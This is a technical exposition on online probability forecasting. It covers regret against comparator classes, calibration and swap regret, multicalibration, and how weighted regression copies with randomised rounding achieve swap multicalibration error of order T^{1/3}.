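The variance of $\bar y$ is $1/(4T)$, so always predicting 1/2 has expected regret 1/4 for every $T$. No forecaster can have lower expected regret, because 1/2 is the best prediction for each toss.

The same 1/4 is the forecaster's expected ℓ2 calibration error, since all rounds fall into one bin. A guarantee about comparators fixed in advance would give 0 here, so calibration needs the version with the supremum inside the expectation.

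For constants, the two versions differ by only 1/4, but for richer classes the gap can grow in proportion to $T$. In the earlier binary-search example, a forecaster who always predicts 1/2 has regret $T/4$ against the best threshold rule in hindsight. But any threshold fixed in advance loses $T/2$ on average, twice the forecaster's loss, so the expected regret against it is $-T/4$.

### Deterministic and randomised forecasters

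A deterministic algorithm with a regret bound for every sequence also satisfies the stronger guarantee. Its regret against the best rule in hindsight is at most $r(T,\mathcal F)$ for any covariates, weights and labels, so the expected regret over random sequences is also at most $r(T,\mathcal F)$.

This argument also covers an adversary who randomises and adapts, because such an adversary still produces some sequence. If the bound depends on the logarithm of the total weight, which may be random, we can replace the total weight by its expectation. This can only increase the expected bound, because the logarithm is concave.

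A randomised forecaster may have a bound only on its expected regret for each fixed sequence. That is enough against an oblivious adversary, because the forecaster's random draws do not affect the data, which alone determine the best rule in hindsight. It is also enough if the adversary draws the whole sequence at random before play, because we can average the bound over the possible sequences.

An adaptive adversary can make the labels depend on the forecaster's earlier draws. The best rule then depends on those draws too, so a bound proved for fixed sequences may not hold. For example, if a forecaster makes all its random choices before the first round, the adversary can learn about them from the early predictions and exploit them later.

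Under squared loss, a randomized forecaster can avoid this problem by announcing the average of its random prediction given the data so far. This never does worse in expectation than announcing the random prediction itself. The average depends only on the data, so the new forecaster is deterministic and its bound also holds against adaptive adversaries. If the average is hard to compute, the forecaster can approximate it by running many independent copies of the randomized forecaster and averaging their predictions.

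The forecaster could also use randomness to handle the weights when the only available oracle is a deterministic algorithm with regret at most $R(T)$ on unweighted rounds. After each prediction, it could pass the round to the oracle with probability equal to the round's weight $\alpha_t$, and otherwise restore the oracle's previous state. On the rounds passed to the oracle, its regret against every rule is at most $R(T)$. Since each round is included with probability $\alpha_t$, the expected scaled regret against any rule fixed in advance is also at most $R(T)$.

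The best rule in hindsight may benefit from the luck of which rounds the oracle kept. Let $D_t(f)$ be the forecaster's loss minus that of rule $f$ in round $t$, and let $K_t$ be 1 if the oracle kept the round and 0 otherwise. The guarantee then needs an extra term to cover

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha_t-K_t)\,D_t(f).$$

For $N$ rules with predictions between 0 and 1, the expected value of this term is at most $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$. With 100 rules and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 152. The aggregating algorithm handles the weights directly, and its regret is at most 2.3.

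Luo and colleagues meet a sum of the same form when their forecaster draws its announcement at random. In place of $K_t$ they have an indicator of whether the forecaster announced a particular value, and $\alpha_t$ is the probability of that announcement. They use Freedman's inequality, which bounds a random sum by its total variance instead of its number of terms. For $m$ possible announcements and $N$ rules with values between −1 and 1, the deviation for each announcement is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

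$$8\sqrt{\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\Bigr)\ln\frac{2mN}\delta}$$

if the total weight of that announcement is at least the logarithm. Their regression algorithms receive the probabilities as weights, not the random announcements, so these deviations do not enter the oracle's own regret bound.

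## When does small squared error imply calibration?

A forecaster can have a much smaller squared error than every rule in the comparator class and still be miscalibrated. In the earlier example of alternating rain, the forecaster that predicts 75% on wet days and 25% on dry days has a total squared loss of $T/16$ over $T$ days, while the best constant has a loss of $T/4$. The forecaster's regret against constants is therefore $-3T/16$, and its entire loss is calibration error.

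The decomposition of the squared error explains how this happens. If $\bar y$ is the average label over all rounds, the best constant's loss is the forecaster's refinement term plus $\sum_v n(v)(\bar y(v)-\bar y)^2$, which measures how far the bins' averages spread around $\bar y$. Subtracting this from the forecaster's loss gives

$$\text{regret against constants}=\mathrm{Cal}_2-\sum_v n(v)\bigl(\bar y(v)-\bar y\bigr)^2 .$$

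In the example, the two terms on the right are $T/16$ and $T/4$, so a forecaster who sorts the days well can have negative regret despite a large calibration error.

A richer comparator class helps only in part. Adding the rule "1 on odd days, 0 on even days" raises the forecaster's regret to $T/16$, but for any class, a forecaster with information that the rules in the class do not use can beat them all with miscalibrated forecasts. Foster and Hart remark that online least-squares methods, which minimise the Brier score directly, need not be calibrated in general. In *Calibeating Made Simple*, Chen and colleagues make the same point about methods that keep their loss below another forecaster's refinement score. Such a method can still have a calibration error that never vanishes, offset by a low refinement score of its own.

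### Regret within each level set

Within a single level set the forecast is constant, so good sorting cannot offset a wrong label. This suggests measuring regret in each level set separately and adding up the results. The *swap regret* against constants is

$$\sum_v\max_{w}\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}\bigl[(v-y_t)^2-(w-y_t)^2\bigr],$$

where the replacement $w$ may differ from one forecast value to the next. As the decomposition of the squared error showed, the best replacement is the observed frequency $\bar y(v)$, so the swap regret equals $\mathrm{Cal}_2$ on every sequence. In the example, the best replacements are 100% for 75% and 0% for 25%.

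The term "swap regret" comes from game theory, where a player has no swap regret if no policy of the form "whenever you played A, play B instead" would have done better. *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and Reingold, 2023) traces its connection with calibration to Foster and Vohra's 1998 paper. If the replacements must lie on the forecaster's own grid of spacing $1/N$, the best one is within $1/(2N)$ of $\bar y(v)$, and the swap regret is at most $T/(4N^2)$ below $\mathrm{Cal}_2$.

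Fishelson and colleagues prove the equality for randomised forecasters, counting each round toward each possible forecast in proportion to that forecast's probability. If the forecaster says 40% or 41% with equal probability, the round counts as half a round in each bin. The proof is the same because these probabilities only multiply each round's loss, as the weights $\alpha_t$ do in the scaled loss.

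Covariates enter when the replacements are rules instead of constants. Garg and colleagues define the *contextual swap regret* as

$$\mathrm{SReg}(\mathcal F)=\sum_v\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}\bigl[(v-y_t)^2-(f(x_t)-y_t)^2\bigr].$$

The contextual swap regret is at least as large as the external regret, because choosing the same rule in every level set gives the external regret. If the class contains the constants, the contextual swap regret is also at least $\mathrm{Cal}_2$. The next table gives three forecasters' regret per day in the alternating rain. The last column uses a class that contains the constants and the odd-even rule.

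| Forecast on odd / even days | External regret, constants | Swap regret, constants | Contextual swap regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 75% / 25% | −3/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

Only the first forecaster, who is calibrated and also recognises the pattern, has no contextual swap regret.

As with calibration, the forecaster has to repeat its forecasts. If it never does, each level set contains a single label, which some constant fits perfectly, so the contextual swap regret equals the total loss.

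### Multicalibration

A calibrated forecaster can still make systematic errors that cancel. Suppose a forecaster covers two regions, north and south, makes half its forecasts in each, and always announces a 50% chance of rain. It rains on 60% of days in the north and 40% in the south. The forecaster is calibrated overall, but its forecasts are too low in the north and too high in the south.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced *multicalibration* in 2018 to rule this out, as a fairness requirement: forecasts should be calibrated within every group in a large collection, and the groups may overlap. Later work replaced groups with real-valued functions of the covariate. For a function $f$ and a forecast value $v$, let

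$$\rho_v(f)=\frac1{n(v)}\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}f(x_t)\,(y_t-v).$$

The quantity $\rho_v(f)$ is the average product of $f$ and the forecast error within the level set. Papers call it a correlation, without rescaling it to lie between −1 and 1. If $f$ is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, $\rho_v(f)=0$ means that the forecast $v$ is correct on average for that group. If $f$ always equals 1, $\rho_v(f)$ is $\bar y(v)-v$, the ordinary calibration gap. In the example with two regions, suppose $f$ is 1 in the north and −1 in the south. The forecast is 10 percentage points too low where $f=1$ and 10 percentage points too high where $f=-1$, so $\rho_v(f)=0.1$.

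The ℓ2 multicalibration error and its swap version differ only in where the supremum stands:

$$\mathrm{MCal}_2(\mathcal F)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_v n(v)\,\rho_v(f)^2,\qquad \mathrm{SMCal}_2(\mathcal F)=\sum_v n(v)\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\rho_v(f)^2 .$$

The swap error lets the function change with the forecast value, so it is at least as large as the ordinary error. Suppose a forecaster uses ten values equally often, and its errors at each value have a correlation of 0.1 with one of ten functions, a different one for each value, and 0 with the other nine. The ordinary error is then $T/1000$ and the swap error is $T/100$.

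Gopalan and colleagues describe the difference in terms of "bad" forecast values, at which the correlation with some function is large. Ordinary multicalibration ensures that each function has few bad values, but these may differ between functions, so in a large class every forecast may be bad for some function. Under swap multicalibration, most forecasts are good for all functions at once.

They nevertheless regard multicalibration and swap multicalibration as nearly equivalent in practice. The multicalibration algorithms they discuss search for violations at each forecast value separately, so they already achieve the swap version. Rounding the output of any multicalibrated predictor to a coarser grid also makes it swap multicalibrated, but with a much weaker guarantee. An average ℓ1 error of $\alpha$ becomes one of order $\alpha^{1/3}$, and under their bound 0.001 becomes 0.3.

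### A correlated error is a missed reduction in loss

Multicalibration makes no reference to a loss function. Its link with squared loss rests on one line of algebra, which holds for any numbers $v$, $f$ and $y$:

$$(v-y)^2-(f-y)^2=2(f-v)(y-v)-(f-v)^2 .$$

The left side is what the forecaster would have saved by predicting $f$ instead of $v$. Now suppose that within the level set of $v$ the errors have correlation $\alpha>0$ with a function $f$. Instead of switching to $f$ itself, consider the rule $v+\eta f$, which moves the forecast slightly in the direction of $f$. Its average saving over the level set is

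$$2\eta\,\alpha-\eta^2\cdot(\text{average of }f^2).$$

The first term is proportional to $\eta$ and the second to $\eta^2$, so a small enough step always reduces the squared error. If $f^2$ is at most 1, choosing $\eta=\alpha$ reduces it by at least $\alpha^2$ per round.

In the two-region example, $\alpha=0.1$ and $f^2=1$, so $\eta=0.1$ and the correction reduces the average daily loss by $2(0.1)(0.1)-(0.1)^2=0.01$. The corrected rule predicts 60% in the north and 40% in the south, which are the true frequencies. Over 1,000 days its loss is 240, compared with 250 for the constant forecast.

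To cover all level sets, choose for each $v$ the function with the largest correlation, and change its sign if the correlation is negative. The savings then add up to at least $\sum_v n(v)\rho_v(f_v)^2$, and the contextual swap regret can be no smaller. Write $\mathcal F_\beta$ for the functions in $\mathcal F$ whose squares never exceed $\beta$. The result is

$$\mathrm{SMCal}_2(\mathcal F_1)\le\mathrm{SReg}(\mathcal F_4).$$

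The larger class appears on the right because $\eta$ can be as large as 1, so $v+\eta f$ can take values between −1 and 2. This is why Luo and colleagues let the coefficients of their linear rules range over a ball of radius 4. They apply the inequality to announcement probabilities instead of the announcements themselves, but the algebra is the same.

Garg and colleagues proved the online result by adapting two papers about data from a fixed distribution, one by Gopalan and colleagues and the other by Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023). The second paper, *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, contains the calculation with $v+\eta f$. It sets $\eta$ to $\alpha$ divided by the average of $f^2$, which is the best possible choice and reduces the squared error by $\alpha^2$ divided by that average.

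The argument also shows why external regret is not enough. Inside a level set, $v$ is constant, so $v+\eta f$ is a rescaled and shifted copy of $f$. Over all rounds, the corresponding rule would be $p_t+\eta f(x_t)$, which usually lies outside the class because the forecasts $p_t$ vary. It lies in the class if, for example, a single linear rule produces all the forecasts. The best such rule in hindsight therefore has errors uncorrelated with every linear function, like the residuals of an ordinary regression. Gopalan and colleagues note that squared-loss learning without the swap gives this weaker property, called *multiaccuracy*. It requires zero correlation only on average over all rounds, so errors at different forecast values can cancel.

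### From multicalibration back to squared loss

The same identity also gives a converse. Suppose some rule $f$ lowers the loss by an average of $\gamma$ per round within a level set. Dropping the term $-(f-v)^2$, which is never positive, shows that the average of $(f-v)(y-v)$ is at least $\gamma/2$. If the level set is calibrated, the errors $y-v$ average to zero, so the part with the constant $v$ vanishes and $\rho_v(f)\ge\gamma/2$. Globus-Harris and colleagues conclude that a calibrated forecaster whose errors are uncorrelated with every rule in the class cannot lower its loss by switching to one of them, even with a different rule for each forecast value.

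The converse does need calibration. If it rains on 10% of the days with a 50% forecast, always predicting 0 on those days lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.10 per round, even though a prediction of 0 has zero correlation with any error. When the class contains a nonzero constant, multicalibration already includes calibration, so no extra condition is needed.

Multicalibration and the absence of contextual swap regret are therefore the same property when the guarantees are exact. When the guarantees are approximate, their error bounds can differ, since a regret of 0.01 per round in a level set still allows a correlation of 0.1.

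Gopalan and colleagues add a third equivalent property, *swap omniprediction*. Omniprediction means that people with different loss functions can all use the same forecasts and do about as well as the best rule in the class for their own loss. Each person simply chooses the action that would be best if the forecast were the true probability. The swap version lets both the loss and the rule vary with the forecast value. Under mild conditions on the losses, controlling the squared loss in each level set also controls every convex loss there.

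A multicalibrated forecaster can still be inaccurate if the class is poor. In the alternating rain example, always forecasting 50% is multicalibrated if the class contains only constants. Globus-Harris and colleagues give the exact condition on the class under which multicalibration makes a forecaster as accurate as one who predicts the true probabilities. On every subset of the covariates where the true probabilities beat the best constant, some rule in the class must also beat that constant, even if only slightly.

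### Two conditions on the class

The proof uses the rule $v+\eta f$ as a comparator, so $\mathcal F$ must contain it. Garg and colleagues ensure this by assuming that $\mathcal F$ is *closed under affine maps*, meaning that if it contains $f$, it also contains $af+b$ for all numbers $a$ and $b$.

The two regions show what goes wrong otherwise. With $f$ equal to 1 in the north and −1 in the south, the lowest loss per round depends on which versions of $f$ are available:

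| Rules in the class | Lowest loss per round |
|---|---|
| Multiples $af$ only | 0.49 |
| Shifts $f+b$ only | 1.05 |
| All $af+b$ | 0.24 |

The 50% forecaster has a loss of 0.25. This is well below the loss of the first two classes, so its contextual swap regret against them is negative, even though its errors have a correlation of 0.1 with $f$. Only a comparison with the third class reveals this correlation.

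Polynomials of a given degree and regression trees of a given depth satisfy the condition. Neural networks that do not satisfy it can be made to by adding two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Linear rules satisfy it if one coordinate of the covariate is constant. Luo and colleagues fix the first coordinate at 1/2, so adding $2b$ to its coefficient shifts every prediction by $b$.

A finite list of rules is never closed in this sense, unless it contains only the zero function and we allow only $b=0$. But in the level set of $v$, the proof uses only the rules $v+\eta f$ with $\eta$ between −1 and 1, and a grid of $\eta$ values with spacing $1/\sqrt T$ is fine enough. The nearest grid point is within $1/(2\sqrt T)$ of the ideal step, so using it reduces the saving by at most $1/(4T)$ per round, or 1/4 over the whole game.

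The second condition is a bound on the size of the functions, which closure makes necessary. If the errors have a correlation of 0.001 with $f$, they have a correlation of 1 with $1000f$, which is also in the class. Without a bound, any forecaster's multicalibration error is therefore either zero or infinite, so the inequality above is restricted to $\mathcal F_1$ rather than all of $\mathcal F$.

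For linear rules with two or more covariates, no forecaster can keep its regret small against coefficients of every size, as we saw with the adversary that used exponentially growing covariates. We can still get a guarantee for larger functions, but it is weaker. If $f^2$ is at most $B$, then $f/\sqrt B$ belongs to $\mathcal F_1$, and its squared correlations are those of $f$ divided by $B$. The multicalibration error against $\mathcal F_B$ is therefore at most $B$ times $\mathrm{SReg}(\mathcal F_4)$. This improves on the factor of $B^2$ in the theorem of Garg and colleagues.

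### From ℓ2 to ℓ1 error

Squared loss controls squared correlations, but many applications need their absolute values. The bounds for omniprediction, for instance, are proportional to the ℓ1 error, $\sum_v n(v)\,|\rho_v(f_v)|$. As for plain calibration, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_v n(v)\,|\rho_v(f_v)|\le\sqrt{\sum_v n(v)}\;\sqrt{\sum_v n(v)\,\rho_v(f_v)^2}\le\sqrt{T\cdot\mathrm{SMCal}_2(\mathcal F)} .$$

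The factor $T$ appears because the level sets together contain $T$ rounds. The step works for both the swap and ordinary versions.

Together with the bound on $\mathrm{SMCal}_2$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that a contextual swap regret of $R$ over $T$ rounds implies an ℓ1 swap multicalibration error of at most $\sqrt{TR}$. If $R=100$ after a million rounds, the ℓ1 error is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per round. Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when the correlation has the same size in every level set. If that size is 0.01, the ℓ2 error over a million rounds is exactly 100 and the ℓ1 error is 10,000.

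## How is a regression algorithm turned into a multicalibrated forecaster?

A forecaster with low contextual swap regret is multicalibrated, because within each level set it does nearly as well as the best rule for that level set. A regression algorithm guarantees only that it does nearly as well as the best single rule over all rounds together. One remedy is to run a separate copy of the algorithm for each forecast value and train it on the rounds with that forecast, but the copy for 40% may predict 55% for today's covariate. If the forecaster then announces 55%, the round belongs to another level set, whose copy may predict yet another value.

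Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour resolved this circularity in 2007 for repeated games in which a player chooses from a finite list of actions. Their player chooses at random, with probabilities that make its own choices consistent with the copies' predictions. Garg and colleagues adapted a variant of this construction to forecasting with covariates and obtained an ℓ2 swap multicalibration error of order $T^{3/4}$ against linear functions. Luo and colleagues returned to the original construction and lowered the error to $T^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

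### One copy for each forecast value

Let the forecaster announce only the grid values $z_i=i/N$ for $i=0,\dots,N$. It runs $N+1$ copies of a regression algorithm, one per value. In round $t$ it does the following:

1. It shows $x_t$ to every copy, and copy $i$ predicts a number $w_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1.
2. It turns each $w_{t,i}$ into a probability distribution over the two neighbouring grid values, chosen so that the average is $w_{t,i}$. Let $q_{t,i}(j)$ be the probability that this distribution gives to $z_j$.
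3. It finds probabilities $P_t(0),\dots,P_t(N)$ that sum to 1 and satisfy
$$P_t(j)=\sum_{i=0}^{N}P_t(i)\,q_{t,i}(j)\qquad\text{for every }j.$$
4. It announces $z_i$ with probability $P_t(i)$.
5. When $y_t$ arrives, it passes $x_t$ and $y_t$ to every copy, with weight $P_t(i)$ for copy $i$.

The numbers $q_{t,i}(j)$ form a matrix with one column for each copy, and $P_t$ is a *stationary distribution* of this matrix. This means that if a marker's starting point has distribution $P_t$ and it jumps from $z_i$ to $z_j$ with probability $q_{t,i}(j)$, its position after the jump also has distribution $P_t$. Every such matrix has at least one stationary distribution, and the forecaster can use any of them.

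For example, let the grid be 0, 1/2, 1 and suppose the three copies predict 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9:

| Copy for | Prediction | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1/2 | Probability of 1 | Weight $P_t(i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/2 |

The marker can leave 0 but never return, so the stationary probability of 0 is zero. The marker is as likely to jump from 1/2 to 1 as from 1 to 1/2, so the forecaster announces 50% or 100% with equal probability. Neither announcement equals any copy's prediction, but their average, 75%, equals the average of 0.6 and 0.9.

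This is a version of forecast-hedging. Because the distributions in step 2 preserve averages, step 3 implies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N}P_t(i)\,(w_{t,i}-z_i)=0 .$$

In the example, the copy for 1/2 predicts 0.1 more than its value and the copy for 1 predicts 0.1 less, so the gaps cancel. Without covariates, a copy's prediction is roughly the past frequency in its bin, so these gaps are like those in the earlier example with 40% and 41%.

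### Why the copies' regrets add up

Suppose copy $i$ announced a value drawn from its own distribution $q_{t,i}$. Its scaled external regret would be

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P_t(i)\Bigl[\sum_{j=0}^{N}q_{t,i}(j)(z_j-y_t)^2-(f(x_t)-y_t)^2\Bigr].$$

Now add up the copies' losses in round $t$. The loss of the value $z_j$ appears once for each copy, with a total coefficient of $\sum_iP_t(i)q_{t,i}(j)$. By step 3, this coefficient is $P_t(j)$, so

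$$\sum_{i=0}^{N}P_t(i)\sum_{j=0}^{N}q_{t,i}(j)(z_j-y_t)^2=\sum_{j=0}^{N}P_t(j)(z_j-y_t)^2 .$$

The copies' weighted losses therefore sum to the forecaster's own expected loss. Each copy is free to have a different best rule, and subtracting the losses of these rules from both sides gives

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N}\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P_t(i)\bigl[(z_i-y_t)^2-(f(x_t)-y_t)^2\bigr]=\sum_{i=0}^{N}\mathrm{Reg}_i .$$

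The left side is the contextual swap regret, except that each round counts toward the level set of $z_i$ in proportion to the probability of announcing $z_i$. Luo and colleagues call this quantity the *pseudo contextual swap regret*. It is at most the sum of the copies' regret bounds.

The copies learn from the probabilities $P_t(i)$, not from the announcements drawn at random in step 4, so if the regression algorithm is deterministic, the data alone determine every $P_t$. The bound on pseudo swap regret then holds for every sequence of covariates and labels, whatever the draws.

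The bound on pseudo swap regret would hold even if the adversary saw each announcement before choosing the label. Such an adversary could still force an actual calibration error of at least $T/4$, as in the earlier rain example. Low pseudo swap regret is therefore not enough to guarantee calibration, so we need a separate argument that depends on the adversary not knowing the draw.

### Training one copy per round

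Garg and colleagues considered weighting the feedback but saw no clear way to do so, because their regression oracle accepts only pairs of covariates and labels. They instead followed Shinji Ito's 2020 reduction for ordinary swap regret. The forecaster computes the stationary distribution as before, draws one copy from it, and announces a value drawn from that copy's distribution. It then trains only that copy on the round, at full weight.

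The announced value usually differs from the value to which the copy belongs, but by stationarity both have the distribution $P_t$. Counting the round toward the announced value's level set is therefore equivalent, in expectation, to counting it toward the copy that produced that value.

To make the stationary distribution unique, Garg and colleagues also mix a uniformly random grid value into each copy's distribution with probability $1/T$. This adds at most 1 to each copy's expected regret. Two other costs are much larger:

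- **Rounding.** Each copy rounds its prediction to the nearest grid value, which can change the loss in a round by an amount of order $1/N$. They bound the total by $3T/N$.
- **Concentration.** Each copy trains on a random sample of the rounds, so its regret there can differ from the expected value. They allow a deviation of order $\sqrt T$ for every copy, or $N\sqrt T$ in total.

With the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster as the oracle, the copies' own regrets add up to only about $Nd\log T$. The total is thus of order

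$$\frac TN+N\sqrt T ,$$

without the dependence on $d$. Choosing $N=T^{1/4}$ balances the two terms and gives $T^{3/4}$. For a million rounds, $N$ is about 32 and each term is about 31,600, or 0.03 per round. Including the factor of 3, the rounding term alone is about 95,000.

The concentration step must cover every rule in the class at once, so an infinite class needs a limit on its complexity. Garg and colleagues assume that its *sequential fat-shattering dimension* is finite at every scale. This dimension measures how long an adversary can keep choosing covariates for which both labels remain possible by a given margin, and it is finite for every class that a forecaster can learn online. Their guarantee holds with high probability, even against an adaptive adversary.

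They also gave a slower algorithm that keeps the ordinary ℓ2 multicalibration error to about $\sqrt T$, but it works only for finite classes and its running time is proportional to the number of functions. Whether an efficient algorithm could reach $\sqrt T$ for linear functions remained open until Luo and colleagues gave one with an error bound below $\sqrt T$.

### Randomised rounding costs only a variance

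Rounding to the nearest grid value adds a lot of loss because the adversary can choose the label that rounding moves the prediction away from. On a grid of spacing 0.1, a prediction of 0.34 becomes 0.3. If the label is 1, the loss rises from 0.4356 to 0.49, an increase of 0.0544.

Fishelson and colleagues instead use the two-point distribution from step 2. For a prediction $w$ between neighbouring grid values $z$ and $z+\frac1N$, it chooses the upper value with probability $N(w-z)$ and otherwise the lower one. The resulting random value $q$ has mean $w$. For any random value with mean $w$ and any label $y$,

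$$\mathbb E\,(q-y)^2=(w-y)^2+\mathbb E\,(q-w)^2 ,$$

because the cross term $2(w-y)\,\mathbb E(q-w)$ is zero. Rounding therefore raises the expected loss by exactly the variance of $q$, which is

$$(w-z)\Bigl(z+\frac1N-w\Bigr)\le\frac1{4N^2} .$$

In the example, the forecaster rounds 0.34 to 0.3 with probability 0.6 and to 0.4 with probability 0.4. The expected loss rises by $0.04\times0.06=0.0024$, whichever label the adversary chooses. Luo and colleagues use the looser bound $1/N^2$, which gives the same rate.

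The squared loss is well suited to this method because it is smooth. For a loss with a kink, such as the absolute loss, randomised rounding near the kink can still increase the loss by order $1/N$.

### Balancing the two costs

Suppose each copy's regression algorithm has a scaled regret of at most $r$ before rounding. Copy $i$ pays the rounding cost only in proportion to its weight, and the weights in each round sum to 1. The pseudo contextual swap regret is then at most

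$$(N+1)\,r+\frac T{4N^2} .$$

For linear functions, Luo and colleagues run Online Newton Step on the scaled losses, which gives $r$ of order $d\log T$. The total is of order

$$Nd\log T+\frac T{N^2} .$$

Setting $N=(T/(d\log T))^{1/3}$ makes both terms equal to $T^{1/3}(d\log T)^{2/3}$. The correlation argument, applied with the weights $P_t(i)$, gives the same bound for the pseudo version of the ℓ2 swap multicalibration error.

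For $T=10^6$ and $d=5$, $d\ln T$ is about 69 and $N$ is about 24, so neighbouring forecasts are about four percentage points apart. The two terms are about 1,660 and 1,740, which add up to about 3,400, or 0.0034 per round.

That calculation ignores constants, which depend on the regression algorithm. With the explicit bounds for late weights and the total weight of a million spread over 25 copies, Online Newton Step has a pseudo swap regret of at most 28,900. The bound for the full-weight Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster is 1,960, including 434 from rounding. A coarser grid is better for Online Newton Step because each copy adds more to its bound, which falls to about 15,300 with $N=8$.

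The improvement from $T^{3/4}$ to $T^{1/3}$ comes from both changes to the algorithm. Balancing the corresponding terms for each combination gives these rates, without logarithms:

| Rounding | Train one sampled copy | Train all copies with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest grid value | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Randomised | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{1/3}$ |

Weighted training helps more because it removes the $N\sqrt T$ term, leaving only the copies' logarithmic regrets. Randomised rounding then lets the forecaster use a coarse grid, which requires fewer copies.

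### From probabilities to actual announcements

People see only the values the forecaster announces, which it draws at random with probabilities $P_t(i)$. Let $G_i=\sum_tP_t(i)$ be the total weight of the value $z_i$. Over the whole game, the forecaster announces $z_i$ about $G_i$ times, but the exact number and the rounds in which it does so are random. The average product of a function and the forecast error over those rounds may therefore differ from the average over all rounds weighted by $P_t(i)$.

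Luo and colleagues control the difference with Freedman's inequality. Consider a sum of random terms, each between −1 and 1 and with mean zero given the past, and let $V$ be the sum of their conditional variances. For any fixed $\mu$ between 0 and 1, the absolute value of the sum is at most

$$\mu V+\frac1\mu\ln\frac2\delta$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here the terms are the differences between the indicator of announcing $z_i$ and its probability $P_t(i)$, multiplied by numbers between −1 and 1 that depend on the function and the label. The variance in round $t$ is at most $P_t(i)$, so $V\le G_i$. If $G_i\ge\ln(2/\delta)$, choosing $\mu=\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/G_i}$ bounds the sum by $2\sqrt{G_i\ln(2/\delta)}$.

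This choice of $\mu$ is valid because $G_i$ is not random. The adversary is oblivious and the copies are deterministic, so the probabilities do not depend on the draws. Luo and colleagues say that the argument extends to random probabilities.

For each value, the average product thus changes by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{G_i}$. The ℓ2 error squares this and multiplies it by the number of announcements, which is about $G_i$. Each value therefore adds only a logarithm, however often the forecaster announces it. Values with very small $G_i$ need a separate argument, but they contribute little because the forecaster rarely announces them. For a finite class of functions with values between −1 and 1, the result is

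$$\mathrm{SMCal}_2\le6\,\mathrm{PSMCal}_2+384\,(N+1)\ln\frac{6(N+1)|\mathcal F|}\delta ,$$

where $\mathrm{PSMCal}_2$ is the pseudo version of the error.

A cruder inequality, based on the total number of rounds $T$, would allow each sum to deviate by about $\sqrt T$. Even if the forecaster used all $N$ values equally often, each value would then add about $N$ to the ℓ2 error, for a total of $N^2$. Balancing this with $T/N^2$ gives an error bound of about $\sqrt T$ instead of $T^{1/3}$.

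Linear functions form an infinite class, so Luo and colleagues first replace it with a finite cover at scale $1/\sqrt T$. This changes the ℓ2 error by at most a constant factor plus a constant. The logarithm of the cover's size is of order $d\log T$, so the announcements add a term of order $Nd\log T$, the same order as the copies' regrets. The actual ℓ2 swap multicalibration error is therefore also of order $T^{1/3}(d\log T)^{2/3}$, in expectation and with high probability, and the ℓ1 error is of order $T^{2/3}(d\log T)^{1/3}$.

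The constants in this step are large. Extending the bound from the cover to all linear functions raises the coefficient from 384 to 768. With $T=10^6$, $d=5$, $N=24$, $\delta=0.01$ and a cover of $T^{d/2}$ functions, the added term is about 848,000. The error can never exceed a million, so the bound is almost uninformative at that length. After a billion rounds, with $N=213$, the added term is about 0.01 per round.

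A variance calculation gives a much better bound on the expected error. Since the adversary is oblivious, the draws in different rounds are independent. For each value $z_i$, define the vector

$$Z_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\mathbf 1[p_t=z_i]-P_t(i)\bigr)(y_t-z_i)\,x_t .$$

The covariates have length at most 1, so the expected squared length of $Z_i$ is at most $G_i$. In the setting of Luo and colleagues, linear functions with values between −1 and 1 have coefficient vectors of length at most 2. The draws therefore change the sum of $f(x_t)(y_t-z_i)$ by at most $2\|Z_i\|$ simultaneously for every such $f$, and the expected square of this bound is at most $4G_i$.

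If the forecaster announces $z_i$ at least $G_i/2$ times, that value contributes at most four times its pseudo error plus an amount that averages at most 16. It announces $z_i$ less often with probability at most $e^{-G_i/8}$, and this case adds less than 2 on average. Hence

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{SMCal}_2]\le4\,\mathrm{PSMCal}_2+18\,(N+1).$$

With the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth copies, this is about 8,300 after a million rounds, or 0.008 per round. The expected ℓ1 error is then at most about 0.09 per round.

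The order of the steps also matters: Luo and colleagues convert pseudo swap regret to pseudo multicalibration error before accounting for the random draws. If they had started with the actual contextual swap regret, each value would have added a deviation of order $\sqrt{G_i}$, because regret does not square the averages. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these deviations sum to at most about $\sqrt{NT}$. Balancing this with $T/N^2$ gives $N=T^{1/5}$ and a bound of order $T^{3/5}$, which they prove for the actual contextual swap regret.

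### Plain calibration as a special case

If the comparators are constants, the pseudo swap regret is the ℓ2 calibration error with each round counted in proportion to the announcement probabilities. The copies no longer need covariates. Fishelson and colleagues run their weighted version of gradient descent in each copy, with a scaled regret of at most $\ln(G_i+1)+1$. Since the $G_i$ sum to $T$ and the logarithm is concave, the pseudo calibration error is at most

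$$(N+1)\Bigl[\ln\Bigl(\frac T{N+1}+1\Bigr)+1\Bigr]+\frac T{4N^2} .$$

With $N$ near $T^{1/3}$, this is of order $T^{1/3}$ up to a logarithmic factor. For a million rounds and $N=36$, it is about 610, or 0.0006 per round. So the bound for swap multicalibration against linear functions has the same exponent of $T$ as the bound for plain calibration, and the covariates add only a factor that depends on how many there are.

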